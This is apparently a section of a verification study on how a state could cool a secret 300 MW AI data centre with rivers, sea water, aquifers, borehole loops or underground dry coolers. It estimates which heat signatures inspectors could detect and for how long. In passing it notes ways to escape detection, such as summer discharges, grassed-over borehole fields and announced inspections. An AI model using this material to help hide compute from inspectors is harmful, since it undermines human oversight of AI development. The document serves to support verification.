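If the river is 100 metres wide and 2.5 metres deep, it flows at 0.8 metres per second. A typical sideways mixing rate for such a river is about 0.12 square metres per second, so the warm water travels some 27 kilometres before it mixes across the full width. Until then it is concentrated along one bank. Where it has mixed with only a tenth of the river's flow, it is 3.6 °C warmer than the water on the far side.

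Once the heat has mixed through the river, it escapes very slowly. At the rate of surface cooling used later in this section, the extra 0.36 °C would fall by 63% over about 210 kilometres. But sunshine, tributaries and nightfall change a river's temperature by more than 0.36 °C, so a temperature reading far downstream could not by itself reveal the site. Comparing the water at the two banks close to the outfall, or just upstream and downstream of it, would work better.

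### Low flow, heat waves and discharge limits

The river warms more when its flow is lower. At 50 cubic metres per second, the same site would draw a seventh of the river's water and warm the whole river by 1.4 °C.

Regulators usually limit both how much a discharge warms the water and how warm the water can get. The European Union's former directive on freshwater fish allowed a discharge to warm salmon rivers by 1.5 °C and carp rivers by 3 °C, measured at the edge of the mixing zone. It also set maximum temperatures of 21.5 °C for salmon rivers and 28 °C for carp rivers. To stay within the warming limits, the example site would need a river flow of at least 48 cubic metres per second for salmon, or 24 for carp.

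Rivers run low and warm during heat waves, and power stations regularly have to cut output. At the end of June 2025 the French operator EDF stopped a reactor at Golfech because it expected the Garonne to reach 28 °C. Within days, the Swiss operator Axpo had stopped both reactors at Beznau, where the Aare had reached 25 °C. Using seawater reduces this risk but does not remove it. In August 2012 a reactor at Millstone, in Connecticut, shut down for nearly two weeks because Long Island Sound was warmer than the 24 °C its safety rules allowed.

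Warm river water probably wouldn't physically force a hidden AI site to shut down. The newest racks can use river water at up to 38 °C, so a river at 28 °C leaves 10 °C to spare. The French and Swiss reactors stopped because of rules that protect rivers rather than reactors, and governments can waive such rules. In the summer of 2022, France's nuclear regulator temporarily let five power stations exceed their usual limits to secure the electricity supply. A state that had broken a treaty to build the site might well do the same, but the warmer water could then kill fish, which people might notice.

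### Fouling and corrosion

Mussels and barnacles from the water can settle on the pipe walls, and slime can coat the heat exchangers. Operators commonly add chlorine to limit this growth, which leaves traces of chemicals in the discharge. At Hamina, Google stores acids and alkalis for washing the exchangers, as well as small amounts of corrosion inhibitor.

Slow fouling would do little harm to the example site. If deposits doubled the temperature gap at the main exchanger from 3 °C to 6 °C, coolant would reach the racks at 25 °C instead of 22 °C. A blocked intake would be more serious, because the coolant would become too warm within minutes. In August 2025 jellyfish clogged the filters at the Gravelines nuclear plant, and four reactors stopped automatically. A careful builder would therefore install duplicate intakes. Lefdal has two separate pipelines from the fjord, each with its own heat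 exchangers.

Seawater also corrodes ordinary steel. Titanium heat exchangers resist it but cost more. For undersea modules, MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* lists corrosion, sealing and pressure among the engineering problems, and notes that a repair may require lifting an entire module to the surface. Microsoft, which pioneered the idea, has shelved it. Accelerators fail fairly often, so for a state trying to run tens of thousands of them, piping seawater to exchangers on land looks much more practical.

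### How a thermal plume spreads and cools

A thermal plume is the region that a discharge has made warmer than its surroundings. Close to the outfall, the jet of warm water draws in cooler water and mixes with it. Water that is 10 °C warmer is about 0.2% less dense, so it tends to rise and spread out as a layer at the surface. Currents, tides and wind then carry the layer away as it continues to mix. Mixing dilutes the heat but does not remove it. The heat leaves the water through the surface, by evaporation, infrared radiation and direct warming of the air.

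For a small rise in temperature, the extra heat loss is roughly proportional to that rise. Take 40 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, a middling value; still air might halve it and strong wind might double it. If all the example site's heat leaves through the surface nearby, then:

*excess temperature × area = 300,000,000 ÷ 40 = 7.5 million square metre-degrees, or 7.5 square kilometre-degrees*

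The plume might average 1 °C above the water's natural temperature over 7.5 square kilometres, 3 °C over 2.5, or 0.1 °C over 75. The combination depends on mixing, but the temperature rise multiplied by the area stays the same. An enclosed lake of 7.5 square kilometres would settle at about 1 °C above its natural temperature, and one of 1 square kilometre at about 7.5 °C above.

The flow of cooling water does not affect this total. The surface would still have to shed 300 MW if the site pumped 3.6 cubic metres per second and warmed it by 20 °C, or if it added cold seawater to the discharge before releasing it.

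The assumption that the heat leaves the water near the site often fails, because surface cooling is slow. A layer 1 metre thick takes about 29 hours to lose 63% of its extra warmth, and a layer 10 metres thick takes 12 days. In those 12 days, a weak current of 5 centimetres per second would carry the water more than 50 kilometres. In summer, many lakes also have a warm upper layer floating on colder water, and heat released below the boundary may stay there until the layers mix in autumn. The figure of 7.5 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the warming near the site, and most open coasts would not reach it.

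A real plume can fall far below the ceiling, as a model of a Finnish harbour shows. In *Rauman merialueelle purettavan jäähdytysveden ja puhdistetun jäteveden vesistövaikutuksien mallinnus*, Rasmus and Mykkänen (2025) simulated a proposed industrial discharge at Rauma, on the Gulf of Bothnia. In their larger case, an outlet 14 metres down releases 3.9 cubic metres per second at 10 °C above the intake temperature, or about 163 MW of heat. They chose a summer when coastal water exchanged slowly with the open sea, so that the results would be near the worst case.

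Even so, the average warming stayed below 1 °C at the outlet. A rise of 0.1 °C extended about 2.5 kilometres north and 1.5 kilometres west, and brief pulses of 0.5 °C reached about 1 kilometre. Thermal satellites cannot reliably detect warming this small. Halving the flow and doubling its temperature rise produced practically the same plume, as the energy balance suggests.

With 163 MW, the surface calculation gives a ceiling of 4.1 square kilometre-degrees. Warming the whole half-circle of sea within 2.5 kilometres of the outlet by 0.1 °C would account for only about 1 square kilometre-degree, and the small patch of warmer water in the harbour adds little. Most of the heat must therefore have left through water warmed by less than 0.1 °C over a much larger area.

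Rasmus and Mykkänen found that the model agreed reasonably well with six weeks of current measurements, but its grid is too coarse to describe the water right beside the outlet, where weak currents could allow more warming. An enclosed bay would also hold far more of the heat than the water at Rauma, where the outlet is beside a strait with good water exchange.

Discharge from a site that draws on deep water can also be harder to detect in summer than in winter. Water drawn in at 8 °C and discharged at 18 °C is about as warm as the surface of a Norwegian fjord in August, but more than 10 °C warmer than the surface in February. A summer survey that finds no warm patch at the surface is therefore weak evidence that there is no discharge.

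### Open water in winter

Where water freezes, a temperature difference too small to measure from a distance can leave open water in the ice that is visible in an ordinary photograph. Melting a cubic metre of ice takes about 306 megajoules. If all the example site's heat reached the ice, it could melt almost a cubic metre every second, enough to clear about 0.17 square kilometres of half-metre-thick ice in a day.

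The hole in the ice would eventually stop growing, because open water loses heat quickly to cold air. At an air temperature of −10 °C with a moderate wind, the loss might be 250 watts per square metre, so 300 MW could keep at most about 1.2 square kilometres open. In the Rauma simulation, 163 MW thinned the ice up to about 1.5 kilometres away, but the water was completely open only in the harbour basin and just in front of it.

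Fresh water is heaviest at about 4 °C, so warm water discharged into a frozen lake floats only at first. Once mixing cools it below about 8 °C, it is heavier than the near-freezing water under the ice and sinks, carrying some of its heat down. The opening in the ice may therefore be much smaller than the energy balance allows.

Open water in winter also has many innocent causes. Ship traffic already keeps most of Rauma's basin free of ice. Hydroelectric dams release water from deep in their reservoirs, slightly above freezing, which can keep a river open for a long way downstream. The Krasnoyarsk dam does this on the Yenisei, a river that also cooled Soviet plutonium reactors. Springs, rapids, sewage works and ordinary factories keep smaller areas open. Inspectors can use an unexplained opening that returns every winter to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the heat comes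 from computers.

### Effects on living things

A discharge changes the life around it, and local people may notice before any inspector does. Fresh water saturated with air holds about 10 milligrams of oxygen per litre at 15 °C but only about 8 at 25 °C. Fish need more oxygen as they warm up, so the two effects compound each other in a hot summer. The intake kills fish trapped against its screens, as well as eggs and larvae that pass through them. Pumping up deep water can also bring nutrients to the surface and feed algae.

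Some species benefit from the warm water, and fish gather at outfalls in winter. Operators have looked for customers among fish farmers. Green Mountain agreed to supply its 20 °C water to a lobster farm, and Lefdal's operator hopes to warm a salmon hatchery producing six million fish a year. According to MERICS, the harm undersea data centres do during marine heat waves is still poorly understood.

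At the scale of the example site, damage would depend heavily on location. The Rauma results suggest that a well-flushed coast might show little change beyond the harbour. Damage could be greater in a small river at low flow, warmed by several degrees along one bank.

### After the site shuts down

A river carries the warm water away. At 0.8 metres per second, the water travels nearly 70 kilometres in a day, so an inspector who arrived the day after a shutdown would find normal temperatures near the outfall. At sea, a surface layer 2 metres thick would lose 63% of its extra warmth to the air in about two and a half days and 95% in a week, even if it never mixed or moved. Currents usually disperse it sooner. A deep enclosed lake would stay warm for weeks.

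Because the plume fades quickly, a verifier who can watch it continuously can tell when the site is running, but one who relies on occasional satellite passes or on inspections announced a week ahead may miss it. A sudden shutdown in winter can also leave evidence, because fish used to the warm water may die when it turns cold.

Traces of the discharge last longer in ice. By a common rule of thumb for lakes with some snow cover, the thickness of new ice in centimetres is about twice the square root of the accumulated freezing degree-days (the number of days multiplied by the degrees below freezing). After ten days at −10 °C, a former opening would have about 20 centimetres of ice. It would take about two months at that temperature to reach half a metre, so thin ice could still mark the outfall several weeks after the site shut down.

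## Putting heat into aquifers and ground loops

A river can carry the example site's heat tens of kilometres away in a day, but soil and rock conduct heat so slowly that most of it would still be near the site years later. The ground can therefore cool a data centre well at first and then become too warm to use. The trapped heat is also evidence that inspectors could find long after the computers were gone.

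### Open wells and closed loops

An open system pumps groundwater from an aquifer, a layer of sand, gravel or porous rock that water can flow through. The groundwater absorbs heat in a heat exchanger and returns to the aquifer through other wells, often a hundred metres or more away.

A closed loop puts heat into the ground without taking water from it. Builders drill rows of boreholes, lower a U-shaped plastic pipe into each one and fill the gap around it with grout. Water circulates through the pipes and loses heat to the rock through the pipe walls.

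Closed loops work in most kinds of ground. Open systems need a suitable aquifer, but such aquifers are common. *Global application, performance and risk analysis of Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage (ATES)* (Fleuchaus, 2020) cites estimates that they lie beneath about 60% of US land area, and that about 65% of the world's population lives in areas of medium or high suitability. A geological map would therefore do little to narrow a search for hidden sites.

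### Why most systems balance summer against winter

Thousands of Dutch buildings use aquifers for heating and cooling. *Smarter storage* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists data centres among them. Fleuchaus counted more than 2,800 aquifer systems worldwide, about 85% of them in the Netherlands. Nearly all these systems store heat for later use. In summer, a building draws water from a cold well, warms it and puts it into a warm well. In winter, the building draws the warm water back, takes heat out of it, usually with a heat pump, and returns the chilled water to the cold well for the next summer.

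Swedavia's *The world's largest aquifer storage unit supplies energy to the airport* describes how Stockholm's Arlanda airport stores summer heat in an aquifer. Groundwater returns from the terminals at about 20 °C in summer, and in winter the airport uses the stored warmth to melt snow on aircraft stands and preheat ventilation air. Swedavia's permit allows it to pump nearly equal volumes for each purpose, 1.44 million cubic metres a year for cooling and 1.46 million for heating.

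A data centre upsets this balance because it gives off heat all year and can use very little of it. *Simulation-based assessment of data center waste heat utilization* (Dvorak, Zavrel and colleagues, 2020) simulated connecting a data centre of about 1 MW to Eindhoven University of Technology's aquifer system, one of the largest in the Netherlands. The campus was already putting more heat into the ground than it took out, and it had two cooling towers to remove the surplus. In the simulation, the data centre could use the aquifer only when the weather was too warm for cooling towers to cool it alone. It therefore still needed towers, even though it was 300 times smaller than the example site.

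The example site could balance its heat only if somebody else used it. It produces 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the 2.5 terawatt-hours of heating and cooling that Fleuchaus estimates all the world's aquifer systems deliver together. That much heat would meet the needs of about 150,000 households in Central Europe, but a heating network for a city of that size would itself be conspicuous. Without one, the site would have to use the ground only as a heat sink.

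### Wells for the example site

Groundwater that warms by 10 °C removes as much heat as river water does, so the site again needs 7.2 cubic metres per second, or about 25,800 cubic metres per hour. If each well supplies 100 cubic metres per hour, that takes:

*25,800 ÷ 100 cubic metres per hour per well ≈ 258 extraction wells*

The site would also need at least as many injection wells, for a total of more than 500. The assumed flow of 100 cubic metres per hour per well is moderate. University of Cambridge's *System Performance* gives a typical range of 1 to 100 kilograms per second for a well, or about 4 to 360 cubic metres per hour. Eindhoven's system can pump 3,000 cubic metres per hour with its 32 wells. If half of them extract water at any one time, each supplies nearly 190 cubic metres per hour. At that rate, the example site would need about 138 extraction wells.

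The number of wells also depends on how much the water warms. The newest AI racks send water back to the heat sink at about 51 °C, so groundwater could in principle leave the exchanger at 47 °C. If it started at 12 °C, it would warm by 35 °C, and 74 extraction wells would be enough. Counting wells is therefore a poor way to estimate a site's power.

Most countries limit the temperature of injected water to between 15 and 25 °C, and early projects that stored water above 40 °C often suffered from mineral deposits and corrosion. Fleuchaus knew of only five high-temperature systems in operation. A state could waive the limit, but it would still have to deal with the deposits.

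Pumping takes more power than beside a river, because the pumps have to raise the water from below ground and push it back into the aquifer. With a total head of 50 metres and 70% efficient pumps, the example site would need about 5 MW for pumping, or 1.7% of its power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $2.6 million a year.

Construction costs would not be a serious obstacle either. Herrmann, Fleuchaus and colleagues, in *Capital costs of aquifer thermal energy storage (ATES)*, put the cost of Eindhoven's system at about €22 million in 2022 prices. Scaling that in proportion to flow gives roughly €190 million for the example site, whose chips would cost about $3 billion. Difficult geology could raise the figure. Danish systems, many of them in chalk, cost about €1,000 per kilowatt of heating and cooling capacity, compared with about €300 for large systems in general.

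### Clogging

Returning water to an aquifer is harder than taking it out. An injection well pushes water through the narrow gaps between sand grains, where fine particles, gas bubbles, bacteria and minerals can collect. As the gaps close, the pump must push harder to inject the same flow. Andersson reviewed Swedish systems and found that clogging was the main cause of lasting well problems, and that most of it came from dissolved iron turning solid. This happens when air gets into the water, so operators keep the pipes sealed and under pressure.

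In a seasonal system, each well spends part of the year extracting water, which helps wash out whatever has collected in it. The example site's injection wells would run in one direction all year, so the operator would need spare wells to be able to take some out of service and pump them backwards. It would also have to dispose of the dirty water.

Leaving out the injection wells would avoid clogging, but the site would then remove about 226 million cubic metres of groundwater a year. The water table would fall, other people's wells might run dry and the land could sink. Shanghai had this problem in the 1960s after decades of heavy pumping and began injecting surface water to stop the subsidence. Textile factories noticed that the injected water kept its temperature for months and started storing winter cold for summer cooling.

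By 1984 Shanghai was storing 1,100 terajoules of cold a year, using more than 400 wells. This averages about 35 MW over the year, less than an eighth of what the example site would need. Clogged wells, clogged heat exchangers and badly placed wells later forced many of the systems to shut down.

### Thermal breakthrough

Even if the wells stay clear, the injected warm water eventually reaches the extraction wells. Engineers call this thermal breakthrough. The heat moves more slowly than the water, because the water has to warm the sand it passes through. For one pair of wells in otherwise still groundwater, a standard estimate is:

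*time to breakthrough ≈ π × distance² × aquifer thickness × 0.6 ÷ (3 × flow)*

The 0.6 is the ratio of the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of wet sand by 1 °C (about 2.5 megajoules) to the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by the same amount. In an aquifer 50 metres thick, with a flow of 100 cubic metres per hour, breakthrough would take about 17 months if the wells were 200 metres apart and nine years if they were 500 metres apart.

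Hundreds of wells would share the same aquifer, so the total heat matters more than the spacing of any one pair. The example site gives off enough heat each year to warm 380 million cubic metres of wet sand by 10 °C. If the aquifer is 50 metres thick, the warmed area would grow by 7.6 square kilometres every year.

The site could keep running for a time after breakthrough, because its racks can use groundwater at up to 38 °C. If it had only 7.6 square kilometres of aquifer, the water would arrive at 12 °C in the first year, 22 °C in the second, 32 °C in the third and 42 °C in the fourth, which is too warm. A real aquifer would warm less evenly, because some water takes short paths between the wells and arrives early. The layers above and below would also absorb some of the heat. As a rough guide, ten years of operation would take about 25 square kilometres of aquifer. Injecting water at 47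 °C would reduce the number of wells, but the site could not use that water again after breakthrough.

### Borehole loops and ground saturation

Designers of closed loops often assume that each metre of borehole can transfer around 50 watts. For the example site, this gives:

*300,000,000 W ÷ 50 W per metre = 6,000,000 metres, or 40,000 boreholes of 150 metres*

Boreholes 6 metres apart each occupy 36 square metres, so the field would cover 1.44 square kilometres. It would contain at least 12,000 kilometres of pipe. If each drilling rig finished one borehole a day, 100 rigs would need more than a year. Satellites could easily detect work on that scale, although grass or a car park might cover the finished field.

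The figure of 50 watts per metre is misleading for a data centre. *Three Years Monitoring of a Borehole Thermal Energy Store*, about a British office building, distinguishes local warming from a temperature change across the whole field. The ground close to each pipe warms while the system is running because it cannot conduct the heat away quickly enough. The average temperature of the whole field rises or falls if the heat going in and out does not balance over the year. A figure such as 50 watts per metre allows for the local warming in a system that runs for part of the year, but it does not show how long a field can absorb heat without a break.

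That depends on the volume of ground. The example field encloses 216 million cubic metres, and each cubic metre takes about 2.2 megajoules to warm by 1 °C. If no heat escapes, then in one year the ground warms by:

*9,460,000,000 MJ ÷ (216,000,000 × 2.2) ≈ 20 °C*

Very little heat would escape in that time. The time that heat takes to spread through the ground by conduction is roughly:

*time ≈ distance² ÷ diffusivity*

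Diffusivity measures how quickly a temperature change spreads through a material, and for ordinary ground it is about one millionth of a square metre per second. At that rate, heat takes about 3 years to spread 10 metres and 80 years to spread 50 metres. In one year it spreads less than 6 metres, while the example field is 1,200 metres wide and 150 metres deep. Neighbouring boreholes would start to warm each other within three or four months, so a borehole in the middle of the field would soon be surrounded by ground as warm as itself.

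The loop can supply the racks' cooling circuit directly if its water returns from the ground at no more than 41 °C. Ground that starts at 12 °C and warms by 20 °C a year would reach that temperature after about 18 months. The loop would fail sooner, because its water has to be warmer than the ground to give up heat. At 50 watts per metre, the returning water might be 10 °C warmer than the average ground temperature, so the loop would work for about a year.

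Many training runs take less than a year, so a state could still carry out a brief violation before the ground saturated. But it would have drilled 40,000 boreholes to cool its chips for a fraction of their working life. Drilling 400,000 boreholes over 14 square kilometres would slow the warming to about 2 °C a year.

### The largest systems built so far

*Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage for low carbon heating and cooling* (Jackson, Regnier and Staffell, 2024) describes existing aquifer systems as supplying between a few megawatts and tens of megawatts.

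Dvorak and colleagues put the design capacity of Eindhoven's system at 25 MW, while Herrmann and colleagues list 60 MW but count heating and cooling together. The heat-flow formula supports the lower figure, since 3,000 cubic metres of water per hour, warmed by the 7 °C that the university aims for, carries 24 MW. The campus uses much less, as its buildings' load ranged from 1.7 MW in winter to 8.8 MW in summer.

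Arlanda's permit allows a peak flow of 200 litres per second but restricts the annual total much more tightly. The example site would use up the airport's yearly cooling allowance in two days and eight hours. Swedavia's installation at the airport already spans an area the size of 100 football pitches.

Ball State University in Indiana has the best published measurements of a closed loop. The university's *Ground Source Geothermal District Heating and Cooling System* describes a plan for 3,600 boreholes, which would make the system the largest of its kind in the United States. *Case Study for the ARRA-Funded Ground-Source Heat Pump Demonstration* (Im, Liu and Henderson, 2016) reports water flow and temperature for a year from August 2015 in the first half of the system, which has 1,803 boreholes, each 122 metres deep. The ground received 71,684 million British thermal units, an average of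 2.4 MW, or 11 watts per metre of borehole.

| System | Wells or boreholes | Design capacity | Load in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven, aquifer | 32 | 25 MW | 1.7 to 8.8 MW |
| Arlanda, aquifer | 11 | 10 MW | 2.3 MW, yearly average |
| Ball State (first half), closed loop | 1,803 | 17.6 MW of chillers | 2.4 MW, yearly average |
| Example site, aquifer | more than 500 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Example site, closed loop | 40,000 | 300 MW | 300 MW |

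Arlanda's average assumes that the 20 gigawatt-hours in Herrmann and colleagues' data is the amount stored each year. The example site would put about 130 times as much heat into the ground as Arlanda stores, and 125 times as much as Ball State's first field received. Comparing design capacities understates the gap, because all three real systems have seasons of low use. At Ball State's measured rate, the example site would need about 183,000 boreholes of 150 metres, rather than 40,000.

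A state could still afford the drilling. Ball State paid $18.70 per foot of borehole, and the regional average was $12. At those prices, the 40,000 boreholes would cost between $240 million and $370 million, and 183,000 would cost up to $1.7 billion. Running the loops takes little energy. Ball State's ground-loop pumps used about 1.3% as much energy as the heat they moved, which would be about 4 MW at the example site.

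### What happened to the ground in practice

Even at 11 watts per metre, Ball State's ground loop became too warm. The undisturbed ground was about 13 °C. In the year before the main measurements, the loop's supply water had monthly average temperatures between 32 and 38 °C, warmer than the outside air in every month. The university added a wet cooling tower to the loop in spring 2015.

Over the measured year, the ground received 4.5 times as much heat as the university took out, and in the previous year 5.7 times as much. The campus needs heating as well as cooling, but its chillers make hot and chilled water at the same time, and Im and colleagues found that this met 78% of the heating demand without drawing on the ground. Unwanted hot water, above 38 °C, went into the boreholes.

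The measured year's surplus heat would have warmed the rock by nearly 6 °C if none had escaped, by the same arithmetic used for the example site. But the loop was a few degrees cooler than the year before. Im and colleagues suggest that the new tower, greater demand for heating, or a shift of work to the university's other plant may explain the cooling. They had no measurements from the tower, so they could not separate these effects. The loop's temperature also depended on how hot the chillers made the water. Ball State is therefore good evidence that unbalanced heat causes trouble, but it does not give a precise rate of ground warming.

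According to the university's manager in the Environmental Resilience Institute's *Ball State University Geothermal*, the heat going in and out must balance over the year, and the tower can release any excess into the air. Eindhoven also relies on cooling towers for surplus heat. Both systems therefore ended up with some of the visible cooling equipment a hidden site would try to avoid, even though their loads were tiny compared with 300 MW.

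*Long-Term Monitoring of a Campus-Scale Geothermal Heat Pump System*, by Fandel, Maxbauer and colleagues, cites earlier monitoring that showed steady ground warming at Ball State and at Stockton College in New Jersey. Its own results, from Carleton College in Minnesota, were less clear. Carleton's two vertical fields have 210 boreholes, about 158 metres deep and 6 metres apart, which is nearly the layout assumed for the example site. Fibre-optic cables in five of the boreholes recorded the temperature at quarter-metre intervals every half hour.

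At certain depths the ground stayed closer to its original temperature in all seasons. Fandel and colleagues attribute this to groundwater flowing through cracks in the rock and carrying heat away. Winter temperatures seemed to rise gradually over three years, but parts of the heating system shut down whenever the loop came close to freezing, which let the ground recover and made the trend unclear. Fandel and colleagues could not identify a long-term rise.

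Carleton's result shows that flowing groundwater can extend the life of a borehole field. The example site would have 190 times as many boreholes and would never take heat back out in winter, so the result is not enough to show that groundwater could make that site workable.

### How an underground plume moves

In an aquifer, the warm water forms a thermal plume that drifts with the natural flow of groundwater. At Wageningen in the Netherlands, groundwater about 95 metres down moves 1 metre a year, according to WUR, the university there. In some gravels it moves more than 1 metre a day. The heat travels at about half the speed of the water because it warms the sand along the way. It would move about half a metre a year at Wageningen, and about 180 metres a year where the water moves 1 metre a day.

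Operators of seasonal heat stores avoid fast groundwater. Herrmann and colleagues report that a store is likely to give back less than half of its heat where groundwater moves faster than 1 metre a day. The flow helps a site that only needs to get rid of heat, but few aquifers could bring in enough cold water to replace what the example site uses, and almost anywhere else the warm region would keep growing. In an aquifer 50 metres thick, with water filling 30% of its volume and moving 1 metre a day, the natural flow would match the site's 7.2 cubic metres per second only across a front 41 kilometres wide.

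Very little of this heat would show at the surface at first. Conduction would take about 80 years to carry heat up from the top of an aquifer 50 metres down. But heat takes only about a month to reach the surface from shallow pipes such as Ball State's main circuits, which lie about 1.5 metres below the ground. Pipes connecting the wells or boreholes to a data centre could therefore melt snow or warm the soil above them while the deeper plume remained undetectable from the air.

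Waste heat stands out much more clearly underground. Before Carleton's system started, the seasons affected only the top 10 metres of ground, and below that the temperature stayed at about 10 °C all year. Sunshine, wind and the time of day do not affect temperature readings taken in a well at that depth. Natural groundwater temperatures can still vary by several degrees within a region, and cities warm the ground beneath them, so inspectors would need measurements from nearby wells for comparison.

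Neighbours might notice changes in the groundwater's level or quality before they notice any warming. Continuous pumping lowers the water level around extraction wells and raises it around injection wells. It can also mix previously separate layers of groundwater, which changes the water's chemistry. Fleuchaus notes that below about 30 °C, this mixing affects water quality more than the warming does.

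### After the site shuts down

The warm plume remains after the pumps stop. A warmed aquifer 50 metres thick loses its heat mainly to the layers above and below. Its centre is 25 metres from either edge, so it would take around 20 years to cool substantially. The middle of a 150-metre-deep borehole field would take more than a century. If groundwater is flowing, it would gradually carry the plume away from the wells, and inspectors would have to look for it downstream.

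The remaining heat could show how much the site had run, as well as that it had existed. Heat released into a river or coastal water leaves no comparable record. Suppose inspectors drill test holes and find an aquifer 50 metres thick that is 10 °C too warm over 15 square kilometres. Multiplying the volume by the temperature rise and by 2.5 megajoules per cubic metre per °C gives about 19 million gigajoules, which is two years of heat at 300 MW. The same total could come from four years at 150 MW, and the estimate would be too low if heat had leaked into the surrounding layers.

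To use that record, inspectors would need permission to drill and some idea of where to do it, since a few test holes could easily miss a plume only a few kilometres across. Checking existing water wells first would be cheaper. Inspectors could also look for the site's own wells or boreholes. An operator can pull out the pumps and seal the tops of the holes, but removing thousands of grouted pipes from 150 metres of rock would be a larger job than installing them.

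## Air-cooled heat exchangers placed underground

Rock and soil that absorb the example site's heat soon become too warm to absorb more. Outside air avoids this problem because it carries the heat away within minutes. A state could hide its dry coolers from above by putting them in an underground chamber connected to the surface by shafts. But removing 300 MW of heat takes a great deal of air, which still has to enter and leave through the shafts.

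### From the open air to a chamber

Outdoors, a dry cooler's fans draw in fresh air from all sides, and the warmed exhaust rises away. The fans overcome little more than the resistance of the finned tubes, perhaps 150 pascals (about 0.15% of atmospheric pressure).

An underground chamber has no open atmosphere to act as a heat sink, so air or water has to carry all the heat out. *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011), a design for physics caverns in a former gold mine in South Dakota, makes this point for a planned load of up to 27 MW.

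All the cooling air must travel down one set of shafts, through the fins of the dry coolers in the chamber, and up another set. The fans therefore also have to overcome friction in the shafts. The air warms by about 1 °C for every 100 metres it descends, because the weight of the air above compresses it. It cools again on the way up, but only after it has passed through the dry coolers.

### Air flow and shaft area

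If the air warms by 15 °C, the heat-flow formula gives the volume the example site needs:

*300,000 kW ÷ (1.005 × 1.2 × 15) ≈ 16,600 cubic metres per second*

That would fill an Olympic swimming pool every 0.15 seconds. At a speed of 10 metres per second, the shafts need a total cross-section of:

*16,600 ÷ 10 = 1,660 square metres in each direction*

The exhaust shafts need about 5% more than this, because warm air expands.

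Air-cooled heat exchangers placed underground still need large openings. The 20 cooling-tower fans that could serve the example site on the surface would have a combined area of about 475 square metres. The exhaust openings alone would need three and a half times that area, because air carries away much less heat when it does not also evaporate water.

The chamber would be large too. Air usually crosses the fins of a dry cooler at about 3 metres per second, so the finned surface facing the air would cover some 5,500 square metres. As a single wall 10 metres high, it would be 550 metres long.

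### Comparison with mines and road tunnels

Large mines move more air than almost any other underground site, but the example site would need several times as much. *Life-of-Mine Ventilation and Refrigeration Planning for Resolution Copper Mine* (Bluhm, Moreby and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned mine in Arizona, 2,000 metres deep in rock hotter than 80 °C. The design has a main air flow of about 3,000 cubic metres per second and more than 140 MW of refrigeration. The paper calls cooling the mine very challenging but achievable with existing technology.

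At the former gold mine in South Dakota, one 2,000-horsepower fan on the main exhaust shaft can move 500,000 cubic feet of air a minute (236 cubic metres per second). Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Clearing the air* marks the fan complex on a public satellite image.

The Grasberg Block Cave mine in Indonesia gives an idea of the tunnels such flows require. Melo's *Ventilation Planning at the P.T. Freeport Indonesia GBC Mine* describes four intake tunnels and three exhaust tunnels, each 2.6 kilometres long, with a fourth exhaust route beside the ore conveyor. For the neighbouring Kucing Liar mine, *Kucing-Liar (KL) Mine LOM Preliminary Feasibility Ventilation Design* adds two intake and two exhaust tunnels, each 7 metres wide and high, and eight vertical shafts 6 metres across.

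The table is based on an air speed of 10 metres per second in the tunnels and shafts, which is close to the usual safety limit for people on foot in a road tunnel.

| | Air flow (cubic metres per second) | Number needed to match the example site, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution Copper, whole mine as planned | 3,000 | 5.5 |
| Two-lane road tunnel, 60 square metres | 600 | 28 |
| Kucing Liar tunnel, 7 by 7 metres | 490 | 34 |
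| Kucing Liar shaft, 6 metres across | 283 | 59 |
| South Dakota exhaust fan | 236 | 70 |

If the chamber were 300 metres down, digging the shafts would mean removing about a million cubic metres of rock, weighing some 2.7 million tonnes. *Update on the Grasberg and Kucing Liar block cave mines* (Beard, Lara Moran and colleagues, 2024) gives the Grasberg mine's full rate as 150,000 tonnes of ore a day, at which it would move that much rock in 18 days. A new site without a mine's equipment would need much longer. Tunnelling at Kucing Liar began in late 2021, and Beard and colleagues expect the first production in 2028, although that mine is a far larger project than a set of air shafts.

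The shafts would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic metre, they would cost about $1 billion, a third of the price of the site's chips. An existing mine can reduce the cost of the rest of the site. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports that building at Lefdal, the fjord-cooled data centre in a Norwegian mine, costs 40 to 50% as much as building above ground. But few mines have close to 1,660 square metres of airway in each direction, so most of the digging would still be needed. The digging would also give verifiers a chance to find the site before it ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction.

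### Fan power

The electricity that the fans need depends on the flow and on the pressure they must supply:

*fan power = air flow × pressure ÷ efficiency*

At 65% efficiency, the example site would need:

- *16,600 × 150 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 3.8 MW* at 150 pascals, which allows for little beyond the fins;
- *16,600 × 500 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 12.8 MW* at 500 pascals, which allows for shafts and bends as well.

The higher figure is about 4% of the site's power, or 112 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $6.7 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. ABB Review's *Deep breaths* (2013) gives a similar amount, 100 gigawatt-hours a year, as typical for mine ventilation. When Brannon, Beard and colleagues described the Grasberg mine, it had four main fans of 5 MW each in operation, with a fifth to come.

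Dry coolers in an old mine could need far more fan power than the 12.8 MW above if the mine's narrow or winding airways were left as they are. The South Dakota fan moves air through a network of old tunnels and shafts. If it delivers its full flow at full power, it must be working against about 4,000 pascals. Seventy such fans would draw about 105 MW, more than a third of the example site's total.

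Friction rises with the square of the air speed, so doubling the speed to 20 metres per second would halve the area of the shafts but quadruple the pressure lost in them. If the shafts account for 350 of the 500 pascals, the total would rise to 1,550 pascals and the fans would need about 40 MW. A verifier who measured only the size of the openings could therefore misjudge the site's heat output by a factor of two.

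The warm exhaust would help the fans move air. Air that is 15 °C warmer is about 5% lighter, so in a 300-metre shaft it rises as it would in a chimney, creating a draught of about 170 pascals. This draught would also keep some air moving after the fans stopped.

### Hot days and recirculated exhaust

A 15 °C rise is reasonable in mild weather. Water from the racks reaches the dry coolers at 51 °C and must leave at 41 °C or below, so its average temperature is 46 °C. When the outside air is at 25 °C, the water is on average 21 °C warmer than the air. At 35 °C the difference is only 11 °C, and the same fans and fins can remove only about half as much heat, or 157 MW.

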